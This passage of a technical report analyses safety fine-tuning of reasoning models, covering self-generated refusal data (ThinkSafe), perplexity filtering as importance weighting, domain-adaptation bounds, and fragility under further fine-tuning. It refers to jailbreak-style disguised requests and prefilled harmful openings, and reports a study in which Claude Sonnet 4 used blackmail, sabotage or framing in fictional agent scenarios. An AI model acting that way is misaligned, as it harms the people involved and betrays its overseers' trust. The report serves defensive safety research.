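A teacher's responses may be just as safe, but they add the distance D(q ‖ p⁺), which is zero only if q equals p⁺.

ThinkSafe doesn't sample from p⁺, however, because the refusal instruction changes which safe responses the model tends to write. Let r(y) be the factor by which the instruction raises or lowers the probability of response y. After filtering, the training data follows

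q(y) = p⁺(y) · r(y) / r̄

where r̄ is the average of r over p⁺. If the instruction makes every safe response ten times likelier, r(y)/r̄ is 1 throughout and the data matches the ideal target. If it favours some safe responses over others, the data moves away from the target by D(q ‖ p⁺).

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refuses and suggests something safer 6% of the time, and refuses curtly 4% of the time. The ideal target contains only the two kinds of refusal, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and its KL divergence from the model is log(10), or 2.30. With the instruction, the model complies only 2% of the time, but 95% of its refusals are curt. The divergence of these refusals from the original model is higher, at 3.00, and training on them makes the model curter than necessary.

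In exchange, the developers get a usable response 98% of the time instead of 10%. For a request that the model refuses once in ten thousand attempts, sampling from the ideal target would be impractically slow. For requests that the model refuses more often, developers could resample until a safe response appeared, which would show how much the distortion matters. The comparison without the instruction doesn't show this, because it discarded any request that drew an unsafe response in five attempts.

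The wording of the instruction affects safety. On Qwen3-0.6B, placing the instruction after the request made little difference, but asking the model to evaluate the risks, or to examine the intent behind the request, made the trained model less safe. Reasoning accuracy was about the same with all four versions.

The lemma concerns the requests in the training set, and the safety tax appears on other requests, such as mathematics problems. The appendix has a related bound for harmless requests. Suppose some measure scores each response between 0 and 1. On average over the harmless requests, training can change that score by at most

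(1 − a) + √(δ/2)

where a is now the average share of responses to harmless requests that the classifier accepts and δ is the average KL divergence that remains between the filtered data and the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, 1 − a is only 0.0074. But if δ is as small as 0.02 for a whole response, the second term is already 0.1, or 10 points on a test, which is more than the tax in most of the ThinkSafe experiments. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't establish that δ will be small in practice, or that the protection extends to different kinds of request. Whether it does is left to experiment.

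### ThinkSafe compared with data from other models

The next table compares ThinkSafe with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The unsafe score averages the harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful requests with the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four math and science tests.

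| Model | Unsafe score before | Unsafe score, STAR-1 | Unsafe score, ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | Reasoning, STAR-1 | Reasoning, ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 47.7 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
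| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer and never lowered reasoning scores by more than 1 point. It also cut Qwen3-32B's unsafe score from 19.7 to 5.6 while the model's reasoning score stayed level.

Two features of the tests probably inflate the method's results. First, Llama-Guard-3 both filters the training data and judges harmfulness in the tests, so a model could learn to satisfy that classifier. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since filtering with a different classifier gave Qwen3-8B an unsafe score of 5.1 instead of 4.5. Second, ThinkSafe's requests come from WildJailbreak through SafeChain, and WildJailbreak also supplies one of the tests. HarmBench is a separate collection, so it gives better evidence of whether the safety gains extend to other requests. On HarmBench,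 Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 35.1% to 9.1% after ThinkSafe, compared with 24.4% after STAR-1.

STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, so comparing ThinkSafe with training on SafeChain is a fairer test of who should write the responses. Both use the same requests and number of passes through the data, and the main difference is whether DeepSeek-R1 or the model being trained wrote the responses. Across nine models, including Qwen3-14B and 32B, ThinkSafe preserved more reasoning ability than SafeChain in eight, and its average advantage over all nine was 2.7 points. But SafeChain is a weak baseline for safety, because training on it raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe score from 19.6 to 29.4.

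### Where another model's data was safer

R1-Distill-8B is the exception in the table. After STAR-1, it gave harmful responses to an average of 14% of requests across the three harmful collections, compared with 25% after ThinkSafe. The gap was widest on StrongREJECT, with 3.5% compared with 26.5%. But STAR-1 also made the model refuse 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe, and lowered its reasoning score by 3 points. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm might reasonably choose STAR-1 for this model.

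STAR-1 may suit the R1-Distill models because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the dataset's reasoning. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the likelihood of STAR-1's text under two models, using the average negative log-probability of the least likely 60% of tokens in each example. The text was more likely under R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than under Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture and training history. Training on STAR-1 then raised R1-Distill's score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite's score rose by only 0.02, although Granite had started out safer and so had less to gain.

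So text from another model isn't necessarily unlikely text, and STAR-1 may be more likely under an R1-Distill model than under Qwen3. This can't fully explain the exception, because ThinkSafe was safer than STAR-1 on the 1.5B and 7B models from the same family. Difficulty producing refusals doesn't explain it either, since the classifier rejected only 0.48% of the 8B model's refusals, so the cause remains unclear.

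### Exchanging data between models

Lee and colleagues also had models of similar size exchange their training data. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each generated a dataset with the ThinkSafe instruction, then trained on the other's. R1-Distill's safety improved by a reported 14.3%, but Qwen3's reasoning dropped by 22.6%. When Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B exchanged data, R1-Distill's safety improved by 25.3%, but both models lost reasoning ability.

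The exchange isolates the effect of authorship better than a comparison with STAR-1 can, because both datasets use the same instruction and classifier. But the models also differ in ability. R1-Distill-1.5B reasons less well than Qwen3-1.7B, and the exchanged data included ordinary answers to harmless requests, so Qwen3's losses may come from imitating a weaker model. Imitation doesn't explain R1-Distill's losses as easily, because that model learned from the stronger one.

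Qwen3-0.6B also lost more reasoning ability when it trained on data from the larger 1.7B, 4B or 8B models in its family than when it trained on its own data, though the larger teachers often made it safer. Choosing self-generated data over a stronger teacher's may therefore mean giving up some safety to keep more capability.

Training on self-generated text can also do harm if developers edit the text first. In another experiment, the researchers removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the responses to harmless requests. Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, and R1-Distill-7B's unsafe score rose from 29.5 to 44.4. The model had written all the remaining words, but a reasoning model is presumably very unlikely to go straight to an answer. A few improbable tokens at one important point may do a lot of damage while barely changing the average perplexity.

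On-policy reinforcement learning trains on responses sampled from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with one such method, GRPO, on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO preserved slightly more reasoning, but it took over 21 hours, about eight times as long as ThinkSafe, and ended with a worse unsafe score (37.0 against 29.6). When they replaced ThinkSafe's usual loss on harmless requests with the full KL divergence from the reference model at each token, its unsafe score fell to 26.4 and its reasoning score rose from 44.0% to 45.5%, about level with GRPO. Sampling from the current model was apparently not needed here to preserve reasoning.

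### Perplexity and the size of the tax

Lee and colleagues computed the perplexities given earlier for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.55 for ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 for STAR-1, with only the request in the prompt. The figures therefore describe the examples as they appear in training, whereas including the refusal instruction would have made them misleading.

The refusals can have such low perplexity even though the model gave harmful responses to 53% of HarmBench requests. An unlikely turn towards refusal hardly affects the perplexity of a long response, and the reasoning that follows is mostly easy to predict. The sampling settings also favoured likely tokens, which lowers the perplexity further.

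Training on the less likely data, STAR-1, did no measurable harm to Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. The model scored 64.9% before training, 65.0% after STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe did preserve more reasoning than STAR-1 on Qwen3-4B and the R1-Distill models, but data with almost five times the perplexity evidently doesn't always harm reasoning. The amount of training probably matters. STAR-1 involves five passes through 1,000 examples, a small fraction of the training in SafeChain, which lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 4 points.

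The results of Jia and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 by ordinary fine-tuning. R1-Distill's average score on their four reasoning tests was 54.5% both before and after, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 67.7% to 68.1%. In the DGR experiments, training on the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points. The two studies used different models, but they also differed in training and testing. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and cut off responses in the reasoning tests at 5,000 tokens, whereas Jia and colleagues allowed about 32,000.

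The contrast is even greater for DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning on it lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 39 points, while none of the nine models that Lee and colleagues trained on a version of it with low-rank adapters lost more than 5. Since ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests, full fine-tuning on 1,000 near-identical ones was probably far more training than the task required. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' finding that a badly chosen learning rate can exaggerate the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning.

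Gentle training settings don't remove the tax for every dataset. Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for a single pass on R2D-R1, another safety reasoning dataset. Its average on the four tests fell from 67.7% to 59.9%, and its safety scores hardly improved. The content and quality of the data, as well as its likelihood under the model, must account for some of the differences between datasets.

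Rewritten and self-generated data probably reduce the safety tax. The best evidence that authorship itself contributes comes from the matched comparison with SafeChain and the exchange of data between models. The very large reductions come from runs in which ordinary training was unusually destructive. A developer who already trains gently on a good external dataset can expect to reduce the tax by a few points at most.

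These savings do not show how long the safety will last. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models further, in the main experiments or the appendices, and neither group tested them with prefilled harmful openings.

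## Selecting by perplexity as importance weighting

Selecting safety data by perplexity changes which examples the model trains on, whereas rewriting the data changes how each response is worded. Selection can therefore remove whole kinds of situation from the data. Any selection rule amounts to a set of weights on the examples. Statisticians use similar weights, called importance weights, when they have data from one distribution and want to learn about another. The theory of importance weights helps explain what data a model trains on under a perplexity rule and when reweighting can repair the result.

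### The distribution behind a selection rule

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes many fine-tuning methods as a single loss in which each token's negative log-probability has its own weight. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1. A rule that selects whole examples gives all the tokens of an example the same weight w:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ))

Let d(x, y) be the share of the original pool made up by request x with response y. Apart from a constant factor, the weighted loss on the pool equals the ordinary loss on data that follows

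q(x, y) = d(x, y) · w(x, y) / w̄

where w̄ is the average weight over the pool. The model therefore trains on q, whatever the pool looked like.

A perplexity cut-off gives every example below the threshold a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Here q is the pool without its unlikely examples, with the others in their original proportions. Replacing the 1 with another constant only rescales the loss, much as changing the learning rate would.

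A softer rule could set w = p₀(y | x)^β, where p₀ is the reference model and β controls how strongly the rule favours likely responses. If the reference model wrote the whole pool and nobody filtered it, the weighted responses to each request are distributed in proportion to p₀(y | x)^(1+β), which makes the model's most common responses even more common. With β = 1, a 90% to 10% split between two answers becomes 98.8% to 1.2%. The mix of requests changes too, because each request's share is multiplied by the sum of p₀(y | x)^(1+β) over its possible responses. That sum is 0.82 for the request just described and 0.5 for one with two equally likely answers, so the rule favours requests for which the model's answers vary less.

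Raw probability also penalises long responses severely. A response of T tokens has probability PPL^(−T), so with β = 1, a 10-token refusal with a perplexity of 2 gets a weight of about 0.001, while a 100-token refusal with a lower perplexity of 1.5 gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, effectively zero. Setting β to 1/T avoids this by making the weight 1/PPL.

Some methods apply the preference to single tokens and use the current model's probability instead of the reference model's. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) studies a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, whose gradient on the target token's score has size p^α · (1 − p), which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^α. With α = 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a gradient of 0.09, close to the usual 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.02 gets 0.0196 instead of 0.98. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* describes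 the same effect as relaxing the target for an unlikely token towards the model's own distribution. Its formula, 2p − p², gives the second token a target probability of 0.04 instead of 1. If a model usually complies, the token that begins a refusal will be one of these unlikely tokens, and the method will barely teach it. The weight grows as the token becomes likelier, so the model may still learn to refuse, but slowly at first.

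A true importance weight starts from the distribution that the developer cares about. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use the standard definition

w(x, y) = t(x, y) / d(x, y)

where t is the target distribution. (They write it for inputs alone.) The weights average 1 over the training distribution, and the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target.

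A perplexity rule contains no t, so its weights would be correct only if the situations that matter were those in which the model already assigns the safe response a high probability. That is a reasonable target for keeping the model as it is, but a strange one for safety, because attackers look for requests the model does not refuse.

### A worked example

This illustration uses an invented pool of 1,000 safety examples and an invented mix of attacks. The pool is 60% plain refusals, 30% refusals of disguised requests and 10% recoveries, in which the response starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal. Their perplexities are 2, 6 and 20, respectively. The attacks the model will face are 20% plain requests, 40% disguised requests and 40% harmful openings. The table shows what the model trains on under four sets of weights.

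| Weights | Plain refusals | Disguised requests | Recoveries | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Cut-off at a perplexity of 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 1/perplexity | 84.5% | 14.1% | 1.4% | 79% |
| Importance weights for the attack mix | 20% | 40% | 40% | 45% |

The importance weights in the last row are 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for plain refusals, 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for disguised requests and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for recoveries. Both perplexity rules shift the data in the opposite direction from these weights. The softer rule keeps all three kinds, but it cuts the share of recoveries from 10% to 1.4%, while the attack mix contains 40%.

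The effective sample size indicates how much information survives the weighting. It is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For the attack mix, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

0.6 · 0.33² + 0.3 · 1.33² + 0.1 · 4² = 2.2

so the effective sample size is 1/2.2, or 45%. The 1,000 weighted examples estimate the loss on the attack mix about as precisely as 455 examples drawn directly from it would. The figure measures precision and says nothing about relevance. Weighting by 1/perplexity scores 79% because it leans on the plentiful plain refusals, which are the examples the attack mix needs least.

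After the cut-off, no weights can produce the attack mix, because the formula would divide 0.4 by zero for both of the missing kinds. A standard correction for biased selection doesn't help either. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines each example's weight as the overall probability of selection divided by that example's probability of selection. In the survey, selection depends only on the input, but perplexity also depends on the response, so the selection probability here must account for both. Every example that passed the cut-off had a selection probability of 1, so each gets the same weight, 0.6, and the mix of the training set doesn't change.

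A developer could keep the correction possible by retaining a random tenth of the examples above the cut-off. The selected set would then have 600 plain refusals, 30 disguised requests and 10 recoveries. It could be reweighted to match the attack mix, but each recovery would have a weight of 25.6, and the effective sample size would be about 47 examples, or 7% of the set.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) states the general rule in terms of support, the set of cases with a probability above zero. Ordinary importance weighting works if the training support matches or covers the test support. If some test cases fall outside the training support, the proposed method splits the test distribution in two. It applies weights to the part that the training data covers and trains directly on labelled examples from the rest. In the invented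 pool, someone would therefore still have to supply examples of disguised requests and recoveries.

A gap in support removes a guarantee, but the model may still behave well there. A language model trained only on plain refusals may well refuse some disguised requests, since it learned a great deal about harmful subjects in pretraining. Whether there is a gap also depends on how finely one divides the cases. Almost every request is new if cases are divided by exact wording, and none is new if the only category is "harmful request". The three categories in the example are useful only to the extent that learning to handle one doesn't teach the model to handle the others.

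### When a few examples carry most of the weight

Importance weights can exist and still be too uneven to use. Cortes and colleagues show that the variance of the weights equals the average squared weight minus 1. They demonstrate the problem with two-dimensional data in which the training clusters were narrower than the test clusters and partly in different places. When the training clusters had 0.75 times the spread of the test clusters, learning with importance weighting was fast. At 0.3 times the spread, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

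The few points in narrow training data that lie far from the centre get enormous weights. Cortes and colleagues also consider two bell curves with the same centre, with the target ten times as wide as the training distribution. The largest weight in a sample of m points then grows roughly as m^0.99, almost as fast as the sample itself, so a few extreme points dominate however much data one collects. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that a weighted classifier converges only if the average squared weight is finite.

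Importance weights in a finite pool are always bounded, but they can still be very large. If the invented pool had only 5 recoveries instead of 100, with plain refusals making up the difference, each recovery would need a weight of 80. Those 5 examples would account for 40% of the training loss, and the effective sample size would fall to 3% of the pool. If 3 of the 5 used the same stock phrase, the model would probably learn the phrase along with the recovery.

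Even with 100 recoveries, training would be uneven. In batches of eight, the size Lee and colleagues used for ThinkSafe, 43% of batches would contain no recovery. In the others, each recovery would count twelve times as much as a plain refusal. Sampling recoveries more often instead of weighting them would make the batches more alike, but the model would see the same 100 examples repeatedly.

People often limit the damage by capping the weights. With a cap of 2, the invented pool would give a mix of 25% plain refusals, 50% disguised requests and 25% recoveries. The effective sample size would rise from 45% to 64%, but the model would be undertrained on recoveries. Kimura and Hino describe a similar compromise, in which each weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. This introduces some bias but improves stability.

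Capping did not help in Cortes and colleagues' experiment. Performance stayed the same until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it got worse. Replacing each weight with the average of similar weights improved performance and sped up learning compared with using the original weights. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation errors. In safety data, a rare kind of example may have a large weight because developers collected too few of them, and capping would then preserve the shortage.

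Collecting more of the rare examples helps more than adjusting the weights. Adding 300 recoveries to the hypothetical pool would bring it to 1,300 examples and raise the effective number of examples for the attack mix from 455 to 1,000. Filtering for low perplexity would discard all 300.

All these calculations assume that the developer knows the attack mix, but in practice the developer has to guess it. The mix also changes, because attackers switch to whatever still works against the model. A modest number of examples of every known kind of attack may therefore be more useful than exact weights for last year's attacks.

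### Why weights fade in deep networks

A soft preference for likely examples might do little harm if the exact weights eventually stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found something like this in image classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the network favoured the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images it labelled as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights.

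The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can usually classify every training example correctly. Once it has done so, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. The loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m measures how far the example lies on the right side of the boundary. With a weight w, the loss becomes

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

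A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. This matters a lot when margins are around 2 and very little when they are in the hundreds. As margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and their positions determine the boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If some boundary separates the training data, gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks slowly, as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

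Until then, the weights affect how fast the classifier learns. It learns fastest when the examples nearest the boundary, which are the hardest, get larger weights. Preferring likely examples tends to give these examples smaller weights. If no boundary separates all the data, the weights permanently affect the solution.

The effect of the weights may fade during training because the network eventually accommodates every example it sees, but an example with a weight of zero has no part in training. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no increase in the margins can make up for it. Xu and colleagues assume that every weight lies between 1/M and M for some finite M, which excludes zero. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the network still assigned more test images to the other class after long training, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the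 balance.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated some of these experiments and also saw the effect of the weights fade on cats and dogs, after about 230 passes through the training data. Vo then tested a different kind of shift by training networks to tell animals from vehicles on an unrepresentative mix of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Importance weighting made almost no difference. But all the models, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50%, which is chance for two classes, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

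The weights probably matter more for language models than for these classifiers, partly because language models are usually fine-tuned for fewer passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. ThinkSafe makes three passes through its data and STAR-1 makes five, so safety training usually stops while the weights still have influence.

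A language model also can't fit all its training data as closely as a cat-and-dog classifier can, because a text may have several acceptable continuations and a harmless request can look much like a harmful one that the model should refuse. When examples conflict, importance weights help determine what the model learns. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, also restored some of the effect of importance weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Many fine-tuning recipes include a penalty similar to L2.

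The effect of the weights could still fade in safety training. A typical dataset pairs each request with one response, and each request appears only once, so a large model could eventually fit every example whatever its weight. In the invented pool, weighting by 1/perplexity gives a plain refusal ten times the weight of a recovery, but this is a difference in margin of only 2.3. Longer training might make up that difference, though the model could also forget more of its other abilities. If a cut-off had removed the recoveries, longer training would only repeat the plain refusals.

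### A filter that kept the easy requests

The closest experiment to this is Lee and colleagues' comparison without the refusal instruction, which kept a request only if all five of the model's responses were safe. The rule comes from *SafeChain* (2025), which applied it to 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, using responses from R1-70B, a reasoning model. *SafeChain* kept 40,000 of the requests and chose one of the five responses to each at random.

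If the model answers a request safely with probability a, and the five samples are independent, the request survives with probability a⁵. Out of 10,000 requests that the model answers safely 90% of the time, about 5,900 would survive, compared with about 24 out of 10,000 that it answers safely 30% of the time. A request has zero weight only if the model never answers it safely, but a weight 243 times smaller leaves very little to learn from in three passes.

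The responses that survive also teach less. For a single request, the KL divergence of the accepted responses from the model is log(1/a), as calculated earlier for filtering. This is 0.11 for the easier request and 1.20 for the harder one. Multiplying it by the chance of survival gives a⁵ · log(1/a), which is largest when a is about 0.82. By this measure, requests that the model already handles fairly well contribute most to training, and those it usually gets wrong contribute almost nothing.

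The filter did not make Qwen3-8B safer. Its unsafe score rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. The 1.7-point rise could be chance, but the filtered data clearly did not produce anything close to the 15-point improvement the model was capable of.

The comparison doesn't isolate selection, because the instruction changes the wording of the refusals as well as the number of requests kept. A better test would draw the same five responses without the instruction and keep a request if at least one was safe. A request that the model answers safely 30% of the time would be kept with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The model would still have written every response without the instruction, so any improvement over the stricter rule would come from the harder requests.

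The 4.5% result also involved some selection. ThinkSafe took its requests from SafeChain, which had already excluded any request that R1-70B failed even once in the five-response test. However, a request that was hard for R1-70B might not be hard for Qwen3-8B.

*GR-SAP* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the model's failures. The model generates safety examples that developers mix into later fine-tuning to preserve its safety. When a classifier finds that the model has answered a harmful request unsafely, the developers keep the request and revise the response into a refusal. *GR-SAP* credits these "difficult" cases with making the model safer than it was originally. The method also uses perplexity, but to filter the requests. It discards those at either extreme because very low perplexity tends to indicate a trivial request and very high perplexity a garbled one.

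ThinkSafe's unsteered filter selects by safety, so its failure is only indirect evidence about selecting by perplexity. The two rules can select different responses. When a model usually complies, a refusal may be unlikely only at its first token. As the example at the start of the report showed, an unlikely opening raises a short refusal's perplexity much more than a long one's. A perplexity cut-off of 2 would discard the five-token refusal in that example and keep the 200-token one, even though the model was equally unlikely to begin either.

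The perplexities of 6 and 20 in the invented pool are therefore more plausible for short responses than for long ones. A perplexity cut-off could discard hard requests when the responses are short stock refusals, much as the five-response rule did. Among long responses with written-out reasoning, it may mostly remove those phrased like other models' writing and keep many of the hard requests.

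## What theory predicts when prompts or weights change

Importance weights can correct for a known mix of attacks if the training data includes some of each kind. If the mix is unknown, developers have to estimate how a model trained on familiar requests will behave on unfamiliar ones. Domain adaptation theory bounds how much worse a model can do when its inputs change. It doesn't cover later fine-tuning, which changes the model rather than its inputs.

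### A bound for unfamiliar requests

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that give each input one of two labels. For safety, the labels could be "refuse" and "answer". A classifier h from some class H learns from requests drawn from a training distribution S and then faces requests from a target distribution T. Its error rate on the target satisfies

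ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate on the training distribution, which ordinary training reduces. The distance d(S, T) depends on the requests but not on their correct labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of training requests and some fraction of target requests, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on both distributions that any one classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both.

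To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong about a target request, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on T. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than their rate of disagreement on S. On S they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

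Suppose a model trained on easy refusals makes errors on 1% of plain requests and is then tested on disguised ones. The class H includes a rule that refuses anything harmful and a rule that refuses anything containing an alarming word such as "bomb". These rules disagree on 2% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones, so half of d is at least 0.78. If λ is 0.04, the bound on the model's error on disguised requests is at least 0.01 + 0.78 + 0.04 = 0.83. The bound is this high because the training data barely distinguishes the two rules, so it must allow for the worse one.

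The 83% figure is an upper bound on the share of disguised requests the model will get wrong. If the model learned the rule about harm, it might get only 3% wrong. A bound this high doesn't guarantee safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. It also doesn't account for anything pretraining taught the model about harm, which could make that rule much easier to learn.

Estimating d from samples adds another term, which grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of its flexibility. With a VC dimension of one billion and a million sample requests from each distribution, that term alone is over 600, while an error rate can't exceed 1. For large language models, the bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for certifying safety.

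*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without labelled target examples, no algorithm can guarantee success unless both the distance and λ are small. In one of its examples, training and target inputs alternate along a line, and all the training points have one label while all the target points have the other. The distance is tiny, but a rule that is perfect on the training points gets almost every target point wrong. The paper also shows that reweighting training inputs to resemble the target can greatly improve results on one task and ruin them on another that looks identical in the training data.

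Labelled target examples help. If they receive a share α of the weight in training, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) · (½ · d + λ). In the example above, giving disguised requests half the weight reduces this bound from 0.82 to 0.41. But with only a handful of such requests, the estimate of the error on them would be noisy.

The bound does not include perplexity. Having the model rewrite or generate its responses doesn't change the requests, so d stays the same. A perplexity filter can increase d if it removes the harder requests, as the cut-off did in the invented data pool. The bound can also cover prefilling attacks, because a harmful opening in the response counts as part of the input.

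### Does training data have to resemble the test?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the content of the responses mattered more than the data's similarity to expected attacks, although the bound might suggest that developers should maximize that similarity. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could use blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to pursue its goal. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

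The researchers generated scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to reason about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. With this data the rate fell to about 3%, although the scenarios resembled the test as closely as before. Increasing this dataset to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

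A dataset of only 3 million tokens did equally well with much less similar material, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model doesn't have to act. On a separate, broader audit, training on this advice also produced better results than training on the near-copies. The wording of the responses was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised its answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

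These results are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit. But a theory with two labels can't distinguish a response that ignores a temptation from one that explains why giving in would be wrong.

The first dataset, which helped least, was also the closest to ordinary filtered self-generated data. If the model misbehaved as often in the training scenarios as in the test, the filter accepted about 78% of its responses. Those responses would have a KL divergence from the model of only log(1/0.78), or 0.25, by the earlier formula. They plausibly taught the model little because they were so close to what it already did. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so their results can't separate the effect of likelihood from that of better reasoning.

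### Fragility as a worst case

The same classifier h appears on both sides of the domain-adaptation bound. Fine-tuning replaces h with another classifier, h′. The bound also applies to h′, but it then depends on ε_S(h′), the error on the original safety data after fine-tuning, which is what we wanted to predict. Even if the requests don't change and d is zero, h′ could fail on every one of them.

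Describing fragility therefore requires comparing models. Let R(π) be the average safety score of a model π on a fixed set of requests. One definition considers every model Q within a KL divergence ρ of π, averaged over the requests:

F_KL(ρ) = R(π) − min R(Q), where D(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

The other considers the models π₁, π₂, … that a particular kind of training produces, up to k steps:

F_steps(k) = R(π) − min R(πₜ), where t ≤ k

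A high safety score doesn't guarantee low fragility under the first definition. If a model answers harmful requests harmfully 1% of the time, there is a model within a KL divergence of 0.5 that does so 22% of the time. Starting from 0.01%, a hundred times lower, reduces the worst case only to about 9%. If the allowed KL divergence rises to log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, the model that started at 1% can become harmful every time.

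The two definitions can give different answers. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. The original and rescaled models were equally fragile by the KL definition, but they learned harmful material at different speeds when trained further. Counting steps comes closer to measuring the actual effort an attacker needs, although the count also depends on the data, the optimiser and the learning rate.

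### Training against the worst nearby model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models to be less fragile in the KL sense. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximises the reward of the worst model within a given KL divergence. It doesn't have to search for that model, because a formula gives its probabilities:

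Q(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y)/λ)

Here r is the reward for a response, and λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in the domain-adaptation bound, is smaller when the KL budget is larger. The worst nearby model is the original with its low-scoring responses made more likely. Substituting it into the reward gives the quantity that FRPO maximises for each request:

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

When λ is very large, this approaches the average reward, and FRPO becomes GRPO, the on-policy method that Lee and colleagues compared with ThinkSafe. For a small budget ρ, the worst-case reward is approximately

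E[r] − √(2ρ · Var(r))

Two models with the same average reward can therefore differ in fragility. If a model scores 0.9 on every response, no nearby model can do worse, because there are no lower-scoring responses to make more likely. If a model instead scores 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest, its worst-case reward at ρ = 0.02 is about 0.84. FRPO concentrates on these rare failures, which filtered self-generated data leaves out.

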